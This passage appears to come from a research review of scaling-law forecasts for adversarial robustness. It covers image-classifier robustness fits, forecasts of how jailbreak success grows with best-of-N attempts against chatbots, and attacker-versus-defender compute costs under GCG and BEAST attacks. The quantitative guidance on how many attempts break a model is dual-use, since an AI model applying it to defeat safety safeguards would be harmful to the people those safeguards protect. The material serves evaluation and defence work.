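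Approach 1 has no floor on the loss, so it predicts that enough compute will reach any accuracy target. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 FLOP, which converts to 88% accuracy. For the same images, Approaches 2 and 3 have loss floors of 0.56 and 0.55, which limit accuracy to about 85% and make 88% impossible with any amount of compute.

Even with the data and formula fixed, a computer's search for the best-fitting parameters can stop in the wrong place. Bartoldson and colleagues started the search from 3,125 widely spaced points for Approach 2, but from a much narrower set for Approach 3. The starting values in that set were 5, 6 and 7 for A, and 6,500, 7,000 and 7,500 for B in the form the search used. The fitted values were 6.0 and 7,000.0. These exactly match starting values, which suggests that the search hardly moved either parameter. The floor of 0.52,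 and the "never" that depends on it, may therefore partly reflect the starting guesses.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) found the same sensitivity in language models. It surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, then refitted three collections of training runs while varying one choice at a time. One collection was the data behind the Chinchilla law, whose original fit is disputed. A fit to that data that started from the published law returned nearly the same law, while a full search from 4,500 starting points found a different law that fitted the data better.

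Their other refits also changed the conclusions. Using one learning rate for every model, instead of tuning it for each, changed the fitted law dramatically. Leaving out the largest models caused a major shift in the recommended balance between model and data. When they kept only runs with at most 18 units of text per parameter, the recommended ratio was below 18 for large budgets. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. In both cases, the result reflected the assumption built into the choice of runs.

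Li and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. This gives extra weight to errors at small values. It should barely affect a fit to accuracies between 57% and 60%, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. It matters more for quantities that approach zero, such as the share of targets that survive many attacks.

Mistakes in counting computation can distort the forecast less than any of these. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so they counted a ten-step attack as 30 forward passes. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 20, because an attack needs only the part of the backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the image. This kind of disagreement multiplies the forecast by at most 1.5, however flat the curve is.

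### Curves that bend

All the fits so far assume that one slope holds from the smallest run to the forecast. Caballero and colleagues drop that assumption. Their formula joins several power laws smoothly, and they call each join a break:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1·f1) · … , with one bracket for each break

Here y is a measure of error and x is the quantity that grows, such as computation. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height and c0 is the initial slope. The first break comes at x = d1. Well below d1, the bracket is close to 1, so it has almost no effect. Well above d1, the bracket behaves like (x/d1)^(−c1), so the slope changes from c0 to c0 + c1. The constant f1 sets how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor.

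Caballero and colleagues compared the broken formula with four simpler ones by fitting each to smaller training sets and testing its predictions on larger ones. The broken formula extrapolated best on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The ordinary power law with a floor was best on 4% and 5%, respectively. None of these tasks involved deliberate attacks, but the result is a warning for robustness forecasts, which mostly use the simpler formulas. The broken formula still failed on some tasks, and on several built from one set of object photographs it had larger errors than a plain power law. The team thought this was probably because the fitted data ended close to a break or before it.

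They also list adversarial robustness among the behaviours that the formula extrapolates accurately, but the evidence is thin. The data come from *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), which reports results for networks of 152 to 638 layers adversarially trained on ImageNet. Its results table contains only five comparable networks, so the test probably used at most five points. Under the 20-step attack in question, the error rate fell from 49.7% for the shallowest network to 45.2% for the deepest.

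At least one of those points had to be kept for the check, leaving at most four for the fit. A formula with one break has six constants, so unless Caballero and colleagues fixed some of them in advance, many different curves would pass through four points exactly. The extrapolation was also short. The deepest network has about four times as many layers as the shallowest, but only 1.2 times as many as the next deepest. The horizontal axis is the computation for one pass through the network, so the curve doesn't show how much computation it takes to train a defence.

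Caballero and colleagues have better support for their argument about the limits of prediction. In the four-digit addition task, error starts to fall much faster once the training set reaches about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they repeated the exercise with simulated noise-free data, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed points from at least 415 examples, almost exactly where error starts to fall faster.

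Nobody can currently foresee sharp breaks beyond the data, and the formula shows why perfect data don't help. For a sharp break with f1 = 0.1 and c1 = 1, the bracket differs from 1 by only about 0.01% halfway to the break, at x = d1/2, and no real experiment would detect that. A gradual break with f1 = 1 has already lowered the curve by a third at the same point, and a fit could use that change.

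The CIFAR-10 curve may not have a break, but runs up to 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP can't rule one out anywhere in the seven or more orders of magnitude between them and the forecast for 88%. If the floor stays at 0.48 but the gap above it starts to close twice as fast, in logarithmic terms, from 10^22 FLOP onwards, the compute needed for 88% in the main fit drops from 10^28 to about 10^25 FLOP. A break in the other direction would raise it by even more.

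Long extrapolations can still succeed. Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for small language models and correctly extrapolated to GPT-4, which used over 100,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the fit. But they did this after GPT-4's result was public, and the quantity they extrapolated was a smooth measure of how well a model predicts code. Their success is weak evidence about whether a robustness curve stays smooth over an equally large increase in computation.

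### Testing a forecast before relying on it

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that most did not report checking the law in any meaningful way. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 supplied the code for the analysis. Most of those that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50. There was no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extended. Bartoldson and colleagues did better than most. The comparison in this section is possible because they published their formulas, starting points and exclusion rule, along with the parameters fitted with and without that rule.

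The most direct check is a back-test, which a researcher can repeat with different cut-offs to see how the error grows with the extrapolation factor. Researchers should measure the error in cost as well as accuracy, because a small error in accuracy can correspond to a large error in cost. For the record-setting CIFAR-10 model, at an extrapolation factor of only six, the main fit's accuracy prediction was about one point too low. According to the formula, the model's probable score under the weaker attack, 74.7%, should have required about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, 2.5 times what the run used.

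The existing CIFAR-10 runs allow little back-testing. Of the 28 runs behind the five basic parameters, 21 used no more than a third of the largest run's computation, so a threefold test is possible. A tenfold test would leave 16 runs, all of which used either 5 million or 10 million images. Two dataset sizes can't determine the three unknowns B, β and E, so this test can't estimate the floor. A hundredfold test would leave seven runs. Putting the dropped runs back would add more dataset sizes, but the formula describes those runs badly. A group planning a new study could avoid the problem by training moderately sized models on a wide range of dataset sizes.

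Bootstrapping gives a range of cost forecasts instead of a single one. The researcher draws a new set of runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and recalculates the cost. The researcher repeats this a thousand times or more. Each draw should take whole runs, because points along one training curve are not independent. Each refit should also repeat every step that involved a choice, such as picking the best run in each bin. Some refits will put the floor above the target, so the target is never reached. The share of refits that do this is a useful result, and an average over the finite costs would hide it. Li and colleagues mention one study that removed outlying solutions after bootstrapping. For a cost forecast near the floor, that would discard the refits in which the target is never reached.

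A bootstrap measures uncertainty only within one formula, so a forecast should also try other formulas. A reasonable set would include a power law without a floor, one with a floor and one with a single break. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding out the largest few points available for fitting and keeping the version that predicts them best. The same test can compare any formulas. When several do about equally well, the forecast should give the cost under each. At 75% accuracy, the three CIFAR-10 fits are within a factor of about two of each other, so runs of that size would be little help in deciding which fit is right about 88%.

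With this much uncertainty, the compute required is better stated as a range of orders of magnitude, alongside the assumptions, than as a single figure like "10^28 FLOP". For 75% with perfect data, the evidence supports about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP. For 88%, the formulas and plausible errors considered here allow anything from about 10^25 FLOP to no finite amount being enough.

With perfect data and a fixed budget of 10^25 FLOP, the three fits predict accuracies of 85.7%, 85.2% and 83.1%. A developer could plan around a spread of less than three points. But the same fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach 85% differ by a factor of 2,000.

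## Can attack success at large budgets be predicted from small ones?

Attack success can be predicted at budgets about ten times larger than those measured. For those predictions, the best-tested method was off by less than two percentage points on average. At still larger budgets, the success rate depends on the few targets hardest to break, and small experiments provide little information about them.

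The attacker's scaling curve is much easier to check than the defender's, because another attempt on a chatbot costs a tiny fraction of another training run. Several groups have therefore forecast attack success from a small sample of attempts and then run a large sample to test the forecast.

### Why the average falls more slowly than any single target

If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. The average of this chance over targets with different values of p can still follow a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, reports both patterns in attacks on 159 harmful requests. The chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially for each request, and its average over requests followed a power law for most models.

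A made-up test set shows the effect. Half of its targets have p = 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on without end.

| Attempts per target | Survival of a single target with p = 1% | Average survival over all targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the average survival rate, so the rate follows a power law with an exponent of log10(2), or about 0.30. If p is the chance that a single attempt on a target succeeds, then after N attempts most targets with p well above 1/N have been broken and most with p well below 1/N have not. The survival rate is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1/N.

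The usual smooth version of this argument assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is p^(a−1)·(1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b), where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal one. A smaller a puts more targets close to p = 0. The average survival rate is

S(N) = ∫ (1 − p)^N · p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b), with p running from 0 to 1

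The two powers of (1 − p) combine into (1 − p)^(b+N−1). That leaves the same integral as before with b + N in place of b, so

S(N) = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the second bracket approaches N^(−a), which leaves

S(N) ≈ c·N^(−a), with c = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

If all values of p are equally common, then a = b = 1 and S(N) is exactly 1/(N + 1), so 1% of targets remain unbroken after 99 attempts.

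Only the shape of the distribution near zero affects the exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density near zero behaves like p^(a−1). This explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was an exception in the data. Attack success against it rose faster than any power law because attacks succeeded on every request within the attempts available, so there was no tail of very hard targets.

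The result also means that the exponent depends partly on the list of targets. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to tidy patterns.

### Working a forecast from 100 attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta law into a simple forecasting rule. A tester makes n attempts on every target, measures ASR@n, and estimates a. Dividing S(N) by S(n) cancels the constant c:

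ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^a

Because the measured ASR@n anchors the curve, the forecast depends on only one estimated parameter. Solving for N gives the number of attempts per target needed for a success rate τ:

N = n·[(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/a)

Suppose 100 attempts break 60% of targets, and the question is how many would break 95%. The survival rate has to fall from 40% to 5%, a factor of eight, so N = 100·8^(1/a). With a = 0.4 this is about 18,000 attempts per target. With a = 0.3 it is 102,000, and with a = 0.5 it is 6,400. A smaller exponent makes the attack more expensive. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small exponent means a modest budget is enough, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

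The tester estimates a by finding the values of a and b that make the observed number of successes on each target most probable. This method treats a target with no successes in 100 attempts as probably hard, not impossible.

The estimate of a still has sampling error, because the test set is a sample of the requests an attacker might make. Feng and colleagues derived a formula for that error. When a is near 0.4 and the test set has 159 targets, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.036, even with unlimited attempts on each target. The 95% interval for a is then 0.33 to 0.47, and the forecast for 95% success ranges from about 8,000 to 56,000 attempts. That range leaves out the error in ASR@100, which is about four percentage points.

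More attempts per target can't remove this error, but more targets can. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of a was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 targets.

### How the forecasts did

Hughes, Price and colleagues made the early forecasts of this kind in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024). They fitted a power law to success rates at smaller numbers of attempts per request and extended it to about ten times as many. Their power law describes −log(ASR@N), not the survival rate. The two are almost equal when the success rate is near 100%, but not when it is 60%. In the worked example with a = 0.4, their version would predict that reaching 95% success takes about 31,000 attempts instead of 18,000.

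Feng and colleagues tested this more systematically, using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. They ran all twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, predicted ASR@1000 from them, and repeated the draw five times.

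The anchored formula had a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a weak baseline. The baseline treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts counted as unbreakable. But a request with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts and an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000. The baseline was therefore bound to predict too little success at larger budgets. A power law fitted directly to the small-budget curve, the method Hughes and colleagues used, is a fairer comparison. The anchored formula had a lower error than that too, but by a smaller margin.

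The method stayed reasonably accurate with less data. The mean error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request instead of 100. It was 2.1 points with 80 requests and 2.9 with 40 requests.

Errors in percentage points look small partly because half of the twelve success rates were above 97% by 1,000 attempts. The cost errors are larger:

- For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. On the forecast curve, with the fitted exponent of 0.31, reaching 88.6% would have taken about 3,900 attempts instead of 1,000.
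- For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast was 96.4% and the true figure was 98.7%. The error is less than half as large in points, but with an exponent of 0.64 the forecast curve would have needed about 4,700 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also directly tested forecasts of how many attempts would reach 95% success. For the three cases they report, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. Errors of 4% to 19% are very good, but these forecasts started from 200 attempts per request. The largest extrapolation factor was therefore 2.4, compared with 180 for the forecast of 18,000 attempts in the worked example.

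The fitted exponents ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 across the twelve combinations, and from 0.15 to 0.99 against GPT-4.1-mini alone. In the worked example, reaching 95% attack success takes about 800 attempts with an exponent of 0.99 and about 100 million with an exponent of 0.15. An exponent fitted to one attack therefore can't be used to forecast another.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem in a wider setting. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts, which is equivalent to ASR@N with mathematics or coding problems as the targets. They made predictions from 10,000 attempts spread over a whole dataset and checked them against 10,000 attempts on every problem. Predictions from a Beta distribution fitted to the success counts were at least as accurate as those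 from older methods for every model, budget and number of attempts they tried.

They also explained why a straight line on logarithmic axes predicts badly. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line may also fit the wrong part of the curve. Suppose the survival rate after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2 (invented numbers). It falls from 100% after one attempt to 15% after ten, and a line through those two points predicts 0.4% after 1,000. The true figure is 2.6%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and eventually dominates. In this example, the line underestimates how many attempts a high success rate takes.

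An earlier Beta-based method from Schaeffer and colleagues recovered the exponent on synthetic data with about a tenth of the straight line's error. But Kazdan and colleagues, two of whom had led the earlier work, found that its binning put too many targets near p = 0, which makes attacks appear to need larger budgets.

All of these methods assume that each attempt is an independent draw with an unchanging chance of success, so they don't describe an attacker who learns from failures.

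### Does the exponent stay fixed?

In the Feng test, the forecast success rate was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues noticed the tendency to underestimate and left its cause to future work. Biroli (2026) offers a likely explanation in *Escaping Alignment*: the exponent rises as the number of attempts grows.

Biroli attacked small open models with 400 requests from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, and extended the runs on two of them to 10,000 attempts per request. On one of the two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the local exponent (the slope of the survival curve at a given point on logarithmic axes) kept climbing:

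| Attempts per request | Local exponent, lenient judge | Local exponent, strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts had an exponent between 0.13 and 0.28 throughout this range.

Biroli's alternative to the Beta distribution is a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Under the Beta law, the share of targets below a given p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold step towards p = 0, which keeps the exponent constant. In the tail of a bell curve, the share shrinks by a larger factor at each step, so very hard targets are rarer than the Beta law implies and the exponent grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

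Biroli fitted both laws to data with up to 100 attempts and compared their predictions with the results at up to 10,000. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average error in the base-10 logarithm of the survival rate was 0.09 with the log-normal law and 0.22 with the Beta law. For the 7B model, it was 0.09 with the log-normal law and 0.29 with the Beta law. An error of 0.09 means the predicted survival rate was off by a factor of about 1.2, and 0.29 means a factor of nearly two. Where the local exponent is 0.8, a twofold error in the survival rate corresponds to a 2.4-fold error in the number of attempts.

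Under each of three ways of scoring the answers, the log-normal law had the smallest errors (0.02 to 0.09), followed by the Beta law (0.10 to 0.29) and a plain power law (0.15 to 1.30). The order was the same on 200 HarmBench requests with the lenient judge, where the errors at up to 1,950 attempts were 0.11, 0.19 and 0.78.

This result is stronger evidence about the shape of the curve than about how little sampling a forecast needs. The main fit counted 100 attempts per request, but each attempt was a variation of the request that the model answered 300 times. The fit therefore drew on 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as the run it predicted. The 10,000-attempt runs also covered only two models, neither near the frontier, and mostly one kind of attack.

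The two sets of results are compatible. For the 3B model, the Beta law was as accurate as the log-normal one up to about 300 attempts, while for the 7B model the two diverged within a few hundred. A rising exponent causes little error when a forecast extends the number of attempts by a factor of ten, which is as far as Feng and colleagues went, but it causes more over a factor of a hundred.

### The hardest target in the test set

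Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more drastic departure from the power law. Without a strong attack, they find the usual slow decline in survival. Under a strong attack on a weaker model, the decline eventually becomes exponential:

S(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The exponent ν plays the same role as a. The new constant μ depends on the hardest target. If the chance that an attempt succeeds is arbitrarily close to zero for some targets, μ is zero and the power law continues. If each attempt on the hardest target succeeds with probability h > 0, μ = −ln(1 − h), which is approximately h when h is small. The exponential factor dominates once N is well above 1/μ. In the experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack bent in this way, while the curve for a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

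Biroli accepts that measured curves bend but attributes the bend to the size of the test set. Any finite test set has a hardest target. Once attacks have succeeded against all the others, the survival rate is that target's chance of surviving divided by the number of targets, and a single target's chance of surviving always falls exponentially.

The made-up test set from earlier does this if it stops at the fourth group, where p = 0.01%. Its average survival is 28% after 100 attempts, 11% after 1,000 and 2.5% after 10,000. After 100,000 attempts it is 0.0003%, compared with 4% for the version whose groups continue without end.

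Both explanations lead to the same formula, so fitting the curve more closely won't distinguish them, but changing the number of target requests could. If the bend is a property of the model and the attack, it should stay at the same N when the list of requests grows. Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the bend moved to larger N as the subsets got bigger, as the finite-list explanation predicts.

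In Halder and colleagues' results, the bend depends on the attack, but either explanation would predict this. A stronger attack also raises the success rate on the hardest request in the list, so the bend appears at a smaller budget that the experiment can reach. Biroli's subsets are better evidence, though they come from different attacks, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with the attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Errors by the automated judge are another problem, because a judge that sometimes flags harmless answers makes every target appear to fall eventually.

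Which curve to use also depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast for exactly these 400 requests should use the exponential ending, because those requests will run out. If the requests are treated as a sample of everything an attacker might ask, that ending is an artefact of the short list, since a longer one would contain harder requests.

Small lists of requests also make the far end of the curve unstable. Biroli fitted the log-normal law to a random half of the requests and predicted survival on the other half. For the 3B model under the lenient judge, the average error was 0.46, or a factor of nearly three, because one or two requests determined the tail of each half. The Beta law's error was larger, at 0.59.

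### Targets that never fall

Under any Beta distribution every target falls eventually, because none has p exactly equal to zero. Some real targets may be unbreakable by a given attack, for instance because a filter blocks the request before the model sees it. Feng and colleagues give a version of their law for this case. If a share π of targets never falls, then

ASR@N = (1 − π)·(1 − c·N^(−a))

and the success rate levels off at 1 − π however many attempts the attacker makes.

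In Biroli's runs of 10,000 attempts, the number of requests for which no attempt succeeded depended heavily on the scoring. With the lenient judge, there were none out of 400 for the 3B model and four for the 7B model. When two judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, there were 39 and 43. Under the stricter scoring methods, 86 and 135 of the 200 HarmBench requests still had no successful attack after 1,950 attempts.

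A target that survives every attempt may still be breakable. If it withstands 100 independent attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 failed attempts, that upper bound falls to about 0.03%. Many targets can survive even if the Beta law holds. With a = 0.4 and b = 10, close to the worked example, the law predicts that 38% of targets will survive 100 attempts.

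In a real conflict, more requests would survive than the best-fitting Beta distribution allows. When Feng and colleagues checked the fit, nine of the twelve combinations passed, one was marginal and two failed. The other three tended to have too many requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. One of the two failures was the Llama-3.1-8B case, in which the forecast curve needed 4,700 attempts instead of 1,000.

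### Which way the errors push the cost

The worked example shows how much each of these possibilities could change a forecast. In every row below, 100 attempts break 60% of targets and the exponent at that point is 0.4. The rows differ only in what happens beyond 100 attempts.

| What happens beyond 100 attempts | ASR@1000 | Attempts per target for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent stays at 0.4 | 84% | 18,000 |
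| The exponent rises at the pace Biroli measured | 88% | 3,100 |
| The exponent stays at 0.4, but with an exponential factor for a hardest target with p = 0.1% | 94% | 1,200 |
| 2% of targets never fall | 83% | 57,000 |
| 4% of targets never fall | 82% | 780,000 |
| 5% of targets never fall | 81% | no finite number |

In the second row, the exponent rises by 0.27 with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is the average rise for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct between 100 and 3,000 attempts. The rise was almost the same under both judges.

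If the exponent rises or the curve ends in an exponential, attacks need a smaller budget than the fixed-exponent formula predicts, and a developer who relies on that formula would overestimate the protection. If some targets are unbreakable, high success rates need a larger budget than predicted, or are impossible. These errors could partly cancel, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

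The first 100 attempts do little to show which row applies. An exponential factor with μ = 0.001 lowers the survival rate at 100 attempts by only about 10%, and a fitted exponent that is slightly too high would account for most of that drop. In a test with 159 targets, about 64 would remain unbroken after 100 attempts. The difference between 18,000 and 780,000 attempts depends on whether about six of those 64 can ever be broken.

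By contrast, the forecasts of ASR@1000 all lie between 81% and 94%. As with the image classifiers, performance at a given budget is easier to predict than the budget needed to reach a given level of performance.

A tester who can make more attempts should direct them at the targets that have resisted every attempt so far. Kazdan and colleagues propose a version of this that assigns each new attempt to whichever target currently looks hardest. They show that, for a related estimator, making more attempts on hard targets reduces the error at large N. On synthetic data with one very hard target among many easy ones, their method beat an even split of attempts by a large margin. The benefit was hard to isolate on real datasets.

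### When one success anywhere is enough

A developer may worry more about the first serious failure among all of a model's users than about an attacker who breaks 95% of a list of targets. Forecasting that first failure is a different problem, in which the hardest targets hardly matter.

With a = 0.4 and b = 10, making 100 attempts on every target breaks 62% of them. If there are instead only 100 attempts in total, each on a randomly chosen target, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (b/(a + b))^100, or 98%. This calculation uses only the average success rate per attempt, 3.8%, and the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts.

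When harmful behaviour is much rarer, the risk may come from a handful of unusually effective queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues forecast how this risk grows as a model handles more queries. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. They then fit an extreme-value distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest values in a sample, to predict how high these probabilities will reach in a larger set of queries.

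This forecast depends on the easiest targets, but it has a similar weakness, because a small test may contain none of the queries that matter most. Jones and colleagues say that they did not, among other things, estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts or check whether the test queries captured the extreme tail. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones.

They suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries arrive. The developer would then predict only the next stretch of use from all the queries so far, which keeps the extrapolation factor small.

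## If attackers and defenders both spend more, whose costs grow faster?

In the most direct experiments so far, the defender's costs grow faster. Howe and colleagues found that when a defender increased spending on a classifier, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by increasing spending by a smaller factor. Larger models seemed to favour the defender, which might reverse the result in the long run, but that forecast extrapolates a long way from short training runs.

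### The experiments

Howe and colleagues turned ten Pythia models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5, a newer family, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the less harmful one, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. The team also attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots with harmful questions, but adversarially trained only the classifiers.

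Each step of the main attack, GCG, runs the model many times, so a step against a model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation. To compare sizes, the team often expressed attack computation as a share of the computation used in pretraining, the initial training on general text. Pretraining used the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) for every Pythia model, so 100 steps take up the same share at every size.

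On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded against Pythia about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

### Attack success in log-odds

A success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line describes it badly. Howe and colleagues worked with the odds instead, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Their model is

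log10(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a·log10(κ) + b

where ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attack computation, and a and b are fitted constants. Solving for ρ gives

ρ = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a)

When success is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so ρ ≈ 10^b·κ^a and success grows as a power law. When success is nearly certain, 1 − ρ ≈ 10^(−b)·κ^(−a), so the failure rate shrinks as a power law with the same exponent. Survival curves for repeated attempts also have this form, but κ here measures the length of a single attack that improves as it runs, not the number of independent tries.

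Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time. With a = 1, its success rate rises to 17% with ten times the computation, 67% with a hundred times and 95% with a thousand times. With a = 0.5, the same increases give 6%, 17% and 39%. The formula doesn't allow for unbreakable targets, so it predicts that enough computation will break any target.

A smaller *a* is better for the defender. Under GCG, larger undefended Pythia models generally had a smaller *a* on four tasks and nearly the same *a* on the password and word-length tasks. Under BEAST, another automated attack, larger models in both families had a higher *a* on spam and a lower one on the harmlessness task. So whether *a* rises or falls with model size depends on the task and the attack.

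### What a slope below 1 means

The team's main plot puts the two budgets on one graph. The horizontal axis shows the computation spent on adversarial training, and the vertical axis shows the computation an attacker then needs for 2% success on a single input. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own line. A straight line with slope s on this graph means

attack cost = c·(defence cost)^s

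With a slope of 1, doubling spending on defence would double the cost of attack. Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model they studied.

The table shows what some assumed slopes would mean.

| Slope s | Increase in attack cost from 100 times more defence | Defence needed to raise attack cost 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 times | 100 million times more |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10,000 times more |
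| 0.75 | 32 times | 460 times more |
| 1 | 100 times | 100 times more |

If the slope is 0.5 and both sides spend 100 times more, the attacker needs only a tenfold increase to keep the success rate at 2%. The remaining factor of ten raises the rate to about 17% if a = 1. The slope describes how fast the attacker's cost grows relative to the defender's, and the constant c sets how far apart the two costs start. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't show whether an attack costs more or less than the defence.

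The choice of 2% as the target success rate can affect the plot's slope. In the log-odds formula, adversarial training can lower b, a or both. If it lowers only b, the slope is the same for any target. If it also lowers a, the cost of 50% success rises faster than the cost of 2% success, so the published plot understates what the defence achieves.

The 2% figure is also hard to measure. The team tested each model on 500 inputs, so 2% is about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1.1% and 3.6%. The attack cost therefore has a threefold range if a = 1 and an elevenfold range if a = 0.5.

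### Will larger models tip the balance?

Each line favours the attacker, but the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left. Howe and colleagues argue that if this shift continues, attacking a large enough model will cost more than defending it.

Some of the shift would appear even if larger models were no better at learning robustness. If a model is ten times larger but needs the same number of training steps and withstands the same number of attack steps, both costs rise tenfold because each step costs ten times as much. On the smaller model's line, which has a slope of 0.5, spending ten times more on defence would raise attack costs only 3.2 times, so the larger model's point sits above that line by a factor of 3.2. The attacker does pay more, but the developer also pays more to pretrain the larger model and run it for every user, and the plot leaves out those costs.

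The rest of the shift would have to come from larger models needing fewer rounds of adversarial training. They did need fewer, but their training attacks also strengthened faster from round to round. The team steadily raised the attack from 8 steps to 64 over each run, and each run lasted 5 rounds for the largest models and 60 for the smallest. By the fifth round, the largest model was training against 64-step attacks and the smallest against attacks of about 13 steps. This schedule may account for some of the large models' apparent efficiency per round.

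Five rounds also give few points for fitting a line. On the published schedule, the computation spent finding attacked examples grew only ten- to twentyfold between the first round and the fifth, compared with about 250-fold for the smallest model. The slopes for the largest models, which matter most for the forecast, are measured over the shortest range.

The crossover, where attacking one input takes more steps than the attacks used in training, is far beyond the data. One round of training attacks 200 examples with at least 8 steps each, or at least 1,600 steps in total. For an attack on one input to take more steps than that, the model would have to keep the attack's success rate below 2% for more than 1,600 steps after a single round. After all five rounds, it would have to do so for more than 30,000 steps. The published GCG tests of adversarially trained models went up to 128 steps.

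Canale estimates that, on the spam task, the computation needed to defend against a fixed attack grows as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78, from two random seeds). Over the sizes studied, defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation to about 0.03%. The exponent for the film-review task was 0.35, with a wide interval. These results support the claim that defending against a fixed attack takes a smaller share of pretraining computation as models grow, but they don't cover attackers whose budgets also grow.

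Canale also proves that if the total cost of defence is a sum of power laws, one for each kind of weakness, the steepest one gradually dominates. A fit to small models then underestimates the exponent for large ones, which is a reason to be cautious about extending such exponents.

Other experiments confirm the slopes more clearly than the shift. Howe and colleagues made the same plot for Pythia on film reviews and for Qwen2.5 on spam and harmlessness, and attackers kept their advantage in every case. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, the adversarially trained Qwen2.5 models covered only a 14-fold range of sizes, compared with about 1,500-fold for Pythia, and differed less from one another in robustness. In a 2024 post on smaller Pythia models, the team found no clean formula relating model size to attack success after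 adversarial training.

### One defence, many targets

The plot compares the developer's one-time cost of defence with the cost of attacking a single input. The attacker's total cost therefore depends on the number of targets. Dividing the defence cost by the attack cost per input gives the number of targets at which both sides have spent the same amount.

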